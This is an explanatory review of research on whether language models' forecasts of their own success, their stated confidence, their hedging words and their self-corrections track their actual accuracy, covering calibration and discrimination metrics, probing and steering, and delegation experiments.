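# Whether language models' assessments of their own ability track accuracy, and what changes their hedging and self-correction

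## What a self-assessment is and how it is checked against accuracy

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People mostly use these models as chatbots, or as agents that carry out longer tasks with tools. Their output often includes remarks about themselves: that they can fix a bug, that they are 90% sure of a date, that the answer is "probably" 42, that the last step was a mistake. Readers want to know how far to rely on such remarks, and people who run agents want to know before paying for a long attempt that fails. Learning to predict text doesn't guarantee that answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times in ten, so researchers have to test whether they are.

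Psychologists call the human capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring (judging one's uncertainty, progress or likely success) and control (acting on that judgment, for instance by changing strategy). The survey also finds no agreed definition for language models, and many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model revises its output. It is easier to start from the models' outputs, four of which matter here.

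### Forecasts, stated confidence, hedging and self-correction

A capability self-assessment is a model's statement or decision about whether it can do a task, usually made before it tries. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected such forecasts for 1,140 Python problems. They prompted models for the probability of success and, separately, for a solution, which showed whether the model succeeded. Forecasts track accuracy if the model solves a larger share of the tasks it rated as likely successes than of those it rated as unlikely. Because a reasoning model can work out a whole solution in hidden text before giving its forecast, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget of such models to zero in this experiment.

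Because a model samples its answers with some randomness, it may get the same question right on some tries and wrong on others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers per question and used the share that were correct as the true probability that the model knows the answer. By this measure, a model can "know" an answer two-thirds of the time. The measure can also count random guessing as knowledge. In an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would score about 0.75 by picking integers at random.

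Stated confidence is a number or category that the model gives for how likely an existing answer is to be right. It concerns that answer, not the model's ability at that kind of problem. A model can be weak at a type of problem and still have good grounds for confidence in one solution that is easy to check. Kadavath and colleagues separate the two judgments. P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before any answer exists, and P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. The model does not write out either number. P(IK) comes from an extra output that they trained on top of the model, and P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the option "True" when asked whether the answer is true or false.

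Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that confidence computed from token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than written confidence does. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for chatbots trained with human feedback, written confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Both findings can hold because the first concerns how well confidence ranks answers, and the second concerns whether its level matches how often the answers are correct.

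Hedging is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "probably" or "I think". It tracks accuracy if hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones, and heavily hedged claims are wrong more often than lightly hedged ones. Measuring calibration also requires translating the words into numbers. Liu and colleagues describe a different standard, which they call faithful calibration. It is met when the wording matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how much the answers vary. A model that gives the same false answer every time without hedging meets this standard even though it is wrong.

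Self-correction is a model's revision of its own earlier step or answer without outside feedback. Backtracking is the point in a reasoning trace where the model turns back to re-check or revise, often at the word "Wait". Self-correction is control in the psychologists' sense, so there may be no number to calibrate. For it to track accuracy, the model has to reopen wrong steps more often than right ones, and its revisions have to be better than what they replace. A rise in the final score doesn't establish the first condition. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then reopens half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones at random. If it repairs 10 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 30 right ones, its accuracy rises to 67%, even though it was no more likely to reopen a wrong answer than a right one.

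### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, write this as Pr(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*. Barkan and colleagues use a cruder measure, overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the share of right answers. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary of miscalibration, one sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy across the bins.

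Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

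Take three imaginary models, each of which solves 6 of the same 10 tasks.

| Model | Confidence on the 6 solved | Confidence on the 4 failed | Average | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 31 points | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0 |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. B's confidence is higher on the solved task in all 24 pairs, so its score is 1.0. A and C each tie on all 24 pairs, and a tie counts as half, so each scores 12/24 = 0.5. B's ECE is larger than its overconfidence because its confidence is 5 points too low on the solved tasks and 85 points too high on the failed ones, and these errors partly cancel in the overconfidence figure but not in ECE.

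B is the worst of the three by overconfidence or ECE, but it is the only one whose confidence helps in choosing between tasks. If a customer accepts the tasks B rates at 95% and refuses those it rates at 85%, every accepted task succeeds. No cut-off achieves this for A or C. However, C's 60% is more useful than B's average of 91% to a customer who must hand over all ten tasks or none. Which property matters depends on the decision, and a single score can hide the difference. The Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong; lower is better), mixes the two properties. A scores 0.33, B 0.29 and C 0.24, so C ranks first even though its confidence does not distinguish between tasks.

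Something very like C has occurred in practice. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, which looks excellent, but its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it never varied.

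Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task, because the evidence that produces the answer also limits what the model can base its confidence on. Two models can therefore differ in AUROC merely because they differ in skill. To correct for this, they use signal detection theory, which measures skill at a two-way choice by a quantity called d'. They compute the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings (meta-d') and divide it by the model's actual d'. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the available evidence. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each, and every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1. On one task, detecting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence,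 GPT-5's d' was more than double that of the other two, but its lead in the ratio was too small to count as a practical difference. The method needs binary questions, and most experiments on open-ended tasks report AUROC.

A model can have a high AUROC without having information about itself in particular, because some questions are hard for everyone and a general sense of difficulty would rank them correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) raised this concern. It compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found each somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's. However, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) analysed written confidence and found that one model's estimate of difficulty was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own. The earlier study trained its predictor and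 the later one used what models write, which may account for some of the disagreement. The origin of the ranking matters a good deal for the claim that a model assesses its own ability, though it hardly matters to a user who only wants to know which answers to trust.

### The early studies, 2022 to 2023

The first studies of these questions tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so their results are historical. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the probabilities they gave to lettered multiple-choice options were well calibrated, increasingly so with size, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. Their P(IK) predictor, trained on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3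 to state its confidence as a number or a word, using its actual success rate on each kind of arithmetic problem as the training label. After training on addition and subtraction, its Brier score was 0.22 on questions with several right answers, better than the 0.34 for a constant guess, but on multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. Xiong and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence without such training. The models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and even GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of only 0.627 over eight datasets. Agreement among repeated answers was a better measure, raising GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 with one stated confidence to 0.927 with five samples.

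Later work shows much of the same pattern. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident before attempting tasks, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes results that vary with the task, the model and how the question is asked.

### Activations, probes and steering

The measurements so far need only the text that a model produces, or the probabilities on its tokens. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Each vector is a list of numbers, typically several thousand. Each layer adds its own contribution to the vector from the layer below, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final total.

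A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for accuracy, a researcher records the activation *h* at a fixed place in the model for many questions, labels each question by whether the model got it right, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The researcher then tests the score on questions not used in the fitting. If the score still separates right answers from wrong ones, the property is decodable. The weights have as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in the same space, and a researcher can move an activation along that direction and observe the effect.

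Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour:

h' = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activation at some layer, *v* is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The model then computes the rest of its output from the steered activation *h'* instead of *h*. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. If steering changes the behaviour in question, the property is steerable.

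Usually, *v* is either the weights of a probe (*v* = *w*) or the mean activation over examples that show the property minus the mean over examples that don't. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, subtract within each question, comparing prompts where a model states high confidence with prompts where it states low confidence. This cancels out the effects of topic and difficulty.

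A probe and a difference of means can give different directions. For example, if activations have two coordinates, the first might hold the property plus some noise and the second the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The groups differ on average only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property, so a direction that detects the property well can be a poor one for steering.

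Values of α don't carry over between papers either. Miao and Ungar rescale *v* to the average length of an activation, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half that length. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) leaves the difference of means at its natural length and mostly uses a multiplier of 1. It tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using one 7-billion-parameter chat model. On average, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but it moved the model the wrong way on roughly a third of the test questions (from 3% to 50%, depending on the set). Steering worked better where the two groups of activations were well separated, and errors in estimating *v* can only make it less reliable.

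A model may not use a property that a probe can detect in its activations. Activations carry information about many features of the input, including its length and subject. If long questions are harder, a probe for "the model will get this wrong" can succeed by detecting length. Even if a direction does reflect the chance of being right, the later layers that produce "I am 95% confident" may not use it. Miao and Ungar think this is the case in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they studied, where their probe for accuracy and their probe for stated confidence have directions almost at right angles. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since probe weights also depend on how a probe cancels noise. In the P(IK) work, Kadavath and colleagues trained the entire model along with the extra output, so their result shows what a model can learn to predict, but not what its activations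 held beforehand.

Steering gives causal evidence that a probe cannot. If adding *v* changes the stated confidence, later layers respond to changes in that direction. But they may not rely on that direction in ordinary use. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will also disrupt a model, so a random vector of the same length is a useful comparison. A null result is just as hard to interpret, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or token, or too small an α.

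### Interventions on text and on activations

The other way to change a self-assessment is to change the text the model reads. Xiong and colleagues tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, for several guesses with a probability for each, and for a judgment of the answer in a new chat session. They also added misleading hints to see whether the answer changed. A researcher can also insert words into the model's own reasoning, such as a false step or "Wait". In principle, none of these methods requires access to activations, although some providers may not let users edit the reasoning.

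Changes to a prompt are hard to interpret because they can affect several things at once. When Kadavath and colleagues added a relevant source document to a trivia question, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose appropriately because the document made a right answer more likely. An instruction to be cautious may lower stated confidence only because the model follows instructions. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, step-by-step prompting improved calibration because accuracy rose closer to stated confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%.

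Activation interventions leave the wording unchanged and let the researcher choose the layer, token and strength. They require access to the model's weights, and the studies by Miao and Ungar and by Braun and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These interventions don't necessarily isolate the intended change better than rewording does, because a difference of means captures whatever distinguishes the two groups, intended or not. Steering confidence can also make the answers worse, as Miao and Ungar found when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

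After either kind of intervention, the experimenter therefore has to measure accuracy again and report calibration and discrimination separately. If a prompt or a steering vector lowered all of model A's stated confidences by 30 points, A would become C, perfectly calibrated on average but still with an AUROC of 0.5. Lowering all of B's by 31 points would give 64% on the solved tasks and 54% on the failed ones, and B's AUROC would stay at 1.0. To improve the ranking, an intervention has to change confidence by different amounts on tasks the model solves and those it fails.

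## Predicting success before attempting a task

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job needs a forecast of whether it will succeed before committing. Barkan and colleagues tested models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments, which used single coding problems, paid work with a penalty for failure, and long software tasks during which the model revised its forecast as it worked.

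### Single coding problems

The 1,140 problems come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks with automatic tests. Barkan and colleagues showed each model a problem, warned it that a later failure would be very costly, and told it to reply with only a percentage predicting its success, without solving the problem. They compared these predictions with results for three families of models (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude), ordering the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks.

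Despite the warning, every model was overconfident, though most ranked the problems better than chance. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise, but most Claude models still ranked problems worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

Overconfidence can also fall because a model solves more problems while its forecasts stay the same. The AUROC trend is better evidence of improvement, though it is based on a few models from one company. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already have successors. They also had to answer without hidden reasoning, so the result applies to quick judgments.

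### Paid work with a penalty for failure

In the second experiment, the model plays a software contractor. It receives nine consecutive job offers, each a BigCodeBench problem that pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model states its chance of success and then accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns the outcome. Everything stays in the conversation for the next offer. The experiment uses 512 (2⁹) such sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable problems.

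Half of the problems are solvable, so the expected profit per offer, in dollars, is

½ × (acceptance rate on solvable problems − acceptance rate on unsolvable problems).

A model that accepts everything makes nothing on average, as does one that refuses everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per offer.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, and its average forecast fell only somewhat. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 gained the most from experience, mainly by accepting fewer jobs. All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50%, even though they had failed half the time.

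A model can earn more without ranking problems any better, by changing its cut-off for accepting jobs. Model B from the previous section gives 95% to problems it solves and 85% to problems it fails. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts every job and makes nothing. Raising the cut-off to 90% earns it the full 50 cents, with the same forecasts. A ranking improves earnings only if the cut-off falls within the range of the forecasts.

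The prompt told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more judicious, so some of the change may come from following that instruction. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for the two models released later. This gave every model the same mix of solved and failed problems, but it removed the problems on which models differ. A model could therefore make the maximum profit by knowing what is hard for language models in general, so profits in this experiment can't show that a model knows anything about itself.

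Barkan and colleagues also argue that the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, so that bad forecasts, not bad choices, explain the poor profits. For each level of earnings *w*, they found the confidence threshold *p* that best separated accepted offers from refused ones, and nearly all decisions fitted these thresholds. They then assumed that a model at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and refusing, which gives an equation for the utility *u* of its earnings:

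p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

This rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

At a threshold of 50%, the next dollar is worth as much as the last one, while at 80% it is worth only a quarter as much, which is strong risk aversion. All the models showed risk aversion.

Barkan and colleagues show that the decisions are consistent, but the rest of their argument is weaker. Any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 produce a utility that rises with earnings, so their rising curves add no evidence of rationality. A high threshold could also reflect a model's discount on its own inflated forecasts rather than risk aversion. If jobs that it rates at 80% succeed half the time, even a risk-neutral model should refuse any job it rates lower. Finally, the model writes its forecast and then its decision on the same line, so the decision may match the forecast only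 because the model has already written the forecast.

### Revising the forecast during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix an issue in a code repository. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventual success. Barkan and colleagues expected these estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task.

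Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates tasks a model solves from tasks it fails, rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. It rose because the models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but then their confidence gradually increased on tasks they went on to fail. AUROC rose step by step for the OpenAI models, except for GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning effort.

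This experiment allowed hidden reasoning, so it partly answers the objection that the coding forecasts were too hasty. The reasoning models did no better than the others on either measure, and some did worse. The Sonnet result is the most worrying for someone supervising an agent, because a forecast made late in a failing task can be less useful than the one made at the start.

### Choosing whether to solve or delegate

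Researchers can also ask a model to decide whether to attempt a task, rather than to forecast its success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering a question and delegating it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, they sampled five answers to each question from the model. A mathematics problem counted as within the model's ability if at least one of the five answers was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

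The rule for mathematics is generous because it counts a decision to answer as right if the model solves the problem at least once in five attempts. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will do this 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), even though a user who asks only once will probably get a wrong answer.

Without training, the models chose to answer too often. On 722 Python problems, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 chose to answer every time, although it solved only 68% on a single attempt. Fine-tuning can correct how often a model chooses to answer without correcting which problems it chooses. Yang and colleagues trained the same model on the right decisions for mathematics problems, along with explanations written by a stronger model. Afterwards it chose to answer 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right.

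Answering every problem would have been the right choice 81.8% of the time. Answering a random 82.4% of problems and delegating the rest would have been right about 71% of the time (0.824 × 0.818 + 0.176 × 0.182). So the trained model had learned something about which problems it could solve, but not enough to beat never delegating. The share of problems it answers can match the share it can solve because answering problems it can't solve offsets delegating ones it can, but this doesn't help a person who relies on the model for a particular problem.

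For this reason, Yang and colleagues mainly report macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often a given decision is right when the model makes it) and recall (the share of cases calling for that decision in which the model makes it). Macro F1 averages this score over the two decisions, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rarer one. In the example above, a model that answered everything would score only 0.45.

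Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on examples, though not in every case. The model wrote a rationale and a decision, and received +1 if the decision matched its measured ability and −1 otherwise. On mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model's macro F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and 87.8% of its decisions were right. Training can change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. Reinforcement learning left this model's ability to solve problems unchanged, but fine-tuning the same model on decisions without explanations left it with 13% of its original mathematics performance. On science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a macro F1 of 0.57 with reinforcement learning and 0.61 after fine-tuning on explanations that it had written itself.

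Some of the improvement could come from recognising which benchmark a problem belongs to. The mathematics questions come from three benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to competition problems, and a model could learn to delegate the competition ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the decisions within each benchmark, so that the number of delegated problems stayed the same but the decisions no longer matched individual problems. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher in macro F1 than the shuffled ones. The models were therefore distinguishing between problems from the same benchmark, but they would have kept most of their score without doing so. Training on mathematics alone also raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's macro F1 on the Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64.

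### Decisions without a stated forecast

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without specially training them or asking them to describe themselves. Models are trained on a great deal of human introspection, so they can produce convincing self-reports whether or not they have access to anything internal. Animals can't report on themselves at all, so researchers who study them sometimes let an animal opt out of a trial when it is unsure.

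In Ackerman's version, the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier answers. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right. The test covered 17 models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately, on scientific and factual questions in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

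A model might do well at this just by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for other variables. Those variables included topic, question length and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

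Ackerman also compared the models' decisions with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options in the earlier test. This correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model, so the decisions seem to draw on something related to the model's own uncertainty. The decisions matched correctness only weakly, partly because a model can be certain and wrong, which makes its uncertainty a poor guide to correctness.

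The practical gains were small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored the better of its two players, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models often relied on misleading cues when deciding whether to delegate. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the model did better. Habits from training probably also interfered, since some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer for themselves.

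Evidence is mixed on whether a model's decisions are more informative about its ability than its stated forecasts. They may be, because a model has less human text to imitate when it chooses in an unfamiliar game. The contract experiment offers some support: Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept about the right number of jobs while its forecasts stayed much too high. But a study that asked models to rate themselves before deciding whether to answer found some cases where the ratings were more informative than the decisions. The Delegate Game doesn't test the question because it has no forecasts to compare with the decisions.

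### Rating effort instead of confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) considered whether confidence is the wrong thing to ask models about. They took six other ratings from appraisal theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people evaluate situations. Three concern competence (effort, understanding and ability) and three concern feeling (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to one's goals). Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on confidence and the other six.

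For most models, ratings of low effort or high ability identified right answers at least as well as high confidence did. Ratings of feeling were of little use. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 6.7 to 10.1 points on average, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and whether the models were proprietary or open. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because choosing the best rating after seeing the results favours ratings that did well by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain all of effort's advantage, since effort also added the most information when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined each rating with confidence.

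Ratings given after an answer aren't forecasts, and a model may rate its effort as high because it has just produced long, laborious reasoning. Effort remained predictive, though, when Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for response length. In a smaller experiment, they asked models to reflect on one of the ratings before answering and allowed them to decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 32.2% right with no reflection, 35.2% after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. The advantage of effort over confidence didn't extend to every model. The two were nearly tied for OpenAI's model (45.6% with confidence and 45.7% with effort), and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with effort.

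Bhattacharyya and colleagues also use F1 to score decisions to decline, and Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it reflected on effort. A higher F1 may only mean that the model declined more often, since a model that fails 72% of the questions would score 0.84 by declining all of them. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because declining at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average.

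Gemini 3.0 Flash and the open models were the ones whose statements were more informative than their behaviour. Their ratings before the task predicted failure to some extent, but the models didn't use those ratings to decide sensibly when to decline. Neither decisions nor statements seem to be the better source in general, so an experimenter who collects only one may underestimate what a model could have predicted.

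Underconfidence has received less attention than overconfidence, but it does occur on particular kinds of question. In the Delegate Game, several models were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope with problems. One Qwen3 model gave itself the lowest possible score when it had no task to do, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 out of 40 throughout. All ten models nevertheless answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, but there were only three questions of each type, so the test could hardly distinguish between abilities. Some of the questionnaire's items concern staying calm or relying on one's coping abilities, so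 a low score may reflect reluctance to claim human traits.

In an informal test that one user posted online, a model estimated its chance of multiplying very long numbers correctly at below 1%, then got 12 out of 12 right with scaffolding, meaning outside help in organising the work. The test had only 12 problems and covered one skill. If the forecast was about an unaided attempt, it may have been accurate, because the scaffolding changed the task.

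### Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

A model may predict its own success well only because it recognizes which tasks are hard for every model. The contract experiment can't rule this out, because it used only tasks on which the models agreed. A stricter test is whether a second model, given the same information, can predict the first model's success equally well.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They fine-tuned each to predict its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using roughly 10,000 graded responses. The predictor saw either the question and the response or, as in a forecast, only the question.

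| Predictor | Model whose correctness it predicts | Accuracy, response shown | AUROC, response shown | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.844 | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.732 |

When Llama's response was visible, Qwen predicted whether it was correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject (it scored 83.5% on the exam, against Llama's 78.3%). A better-informed model can recognize a wrong answer. This is a good reason to have a stronger model check a weaker one's work, but it is little evidence about forecasts, which are made before there is an answer to check.

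When given only the question, the two predictors were about equally accurate, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But accuracy is a poor measure here. Llama gets about 78% of the exam right, so always predicting "right" would be about 78% accurate, as good as either trained predictor. A constant guess also does as well as either predictor for Qwen. If neither predictor beats a constant guess, comparing their accuracies can't show which one has more information about whether the model will be right.

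AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it shows a slight advantage for self-prediction. Averaging over the two models, which removes the effect of one being a better predictor in general, gives an AUROC of 0.755 for a model's predictions about itself and 0.743 for its predictions about the other model. A difference of about one point on some 3,500 test questions may well be noise, though it is in the same direction as the small advantage for self-prediction that Kadavath and colleagues found. If the models have private information about their own ability, it adds very little to what another model can work out from the question.

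Fine-tuning might have hidden some private information by teaching both models the same general patterns. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without fine-tuning, using five smaller models, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. It distinguished Mistral-7B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

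The solve-or-delegate study suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues compared their trained Qwen models with OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model from a different developer, on the 722 Python problems. They estimated each model's success rate on every problem from 32 attempts. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' decisions still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for their own success rates instead, the decisions correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. Delegating the problems that OLMoE failed most often also gave a macro F1 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the Qwen models' decisions did, even though that rule used the results of actual attempts and the Qwen models were given only the problem.

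This shows that the decisions weren't based only on what OLMoE finds difficult. But OLMoE is a limited stand-in for general difficulty, and a comparison with several stronger models would be a stricter test. More importantly, the Qwen models had learned from a record of their own successes and failures on other problems. An outside model trained on the same record might have learned the same strengths and weaknesses without access to the Qwen models' internals, a possibility that Xiao and colleagues tested.

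A stronger reply is that predicting correctness is a poor test of self-knowledge, because whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the model. A model that firmly holds a false belief could inspect its own state perfectly and still predict success, while a better-informed outsider would predict failure. A fairer test would ask the model to predict something it determines itself, such as which answer it will give. Ackerman notes that an early attempt to show that models can predict their own responses failed, but that Binder, Chua and colleagues succeeded in *Looking Inward* (2024) by fine-tuning frontier models to make such predictions.

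Ackerman's own Second Chance Game tests for this ability without fine-tuning. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier session and a message that its answer was incorrect, but doesn't see the answer itself. It then has to choose a different answer, which requires working out what it would have said. In a control condition, the message says only that the response was lost. Many of the models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have.

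A model could also change its answer by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these, for example by testing whether the new answer was usually the model's original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence that models can anticipate their own answers, but the game didn't test whether another model could anticipate them equally well. The result is also of little use for predicting whether an agent will finish a job, because a model can predict its answer exactly without knowing that the answer is wrong.

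## Hedging words as a signal of accuracy

Most people who use a chatbot have to judge how far to trust an answer by its wording, such as whether it contains a word like "probably", because they never see a forecast or a percentage.

### How often hedged answers are right

One way to test a hedge is to measure what share of the answers containing it are correct. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this share the hedge's marker confidence. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are correct, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 80% for that model and dataset. This measure doesn't depend on how confident the phrase sounds to a person. If a model's answers containing "perhaps" were right 90% of the time, "perhaps" would still be a useful signal, provided that figure held up on new questions.

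Liu, Zong and colleagues tested whether such figures hold for new questions, using five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on seven datasets that included common sense, school mathematics, medicine and law. They measured how often answers containing each marker were correct on one set of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on others. The expected calibration error averaged 8.2 points when the new questions came from the same dataset and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. The models' stated numerical confidence had an error of 16.6 points.

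Within a dataset, markers were better calibrated than numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But the comparison favours the markers, because their values were set using questions with known answers, while the numbers were taken as the models gave them. A model can also have a low error within a dataset without hedging usefully, if it is equally accurate whichever hedge it uses.

The error is larger across datasets partly because some datasets are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one dataset and 60% on another, and its "probably" answers are right 85% and 55% of the time. On both datasets, "probably" answers are slightly less accurate than average, but an accuracy estimate for "probably" based on the first dataset would be 30 points too high on the second. Consistent with this, a marker's accuracy tended to rise with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (an average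 correlation of 0.76).

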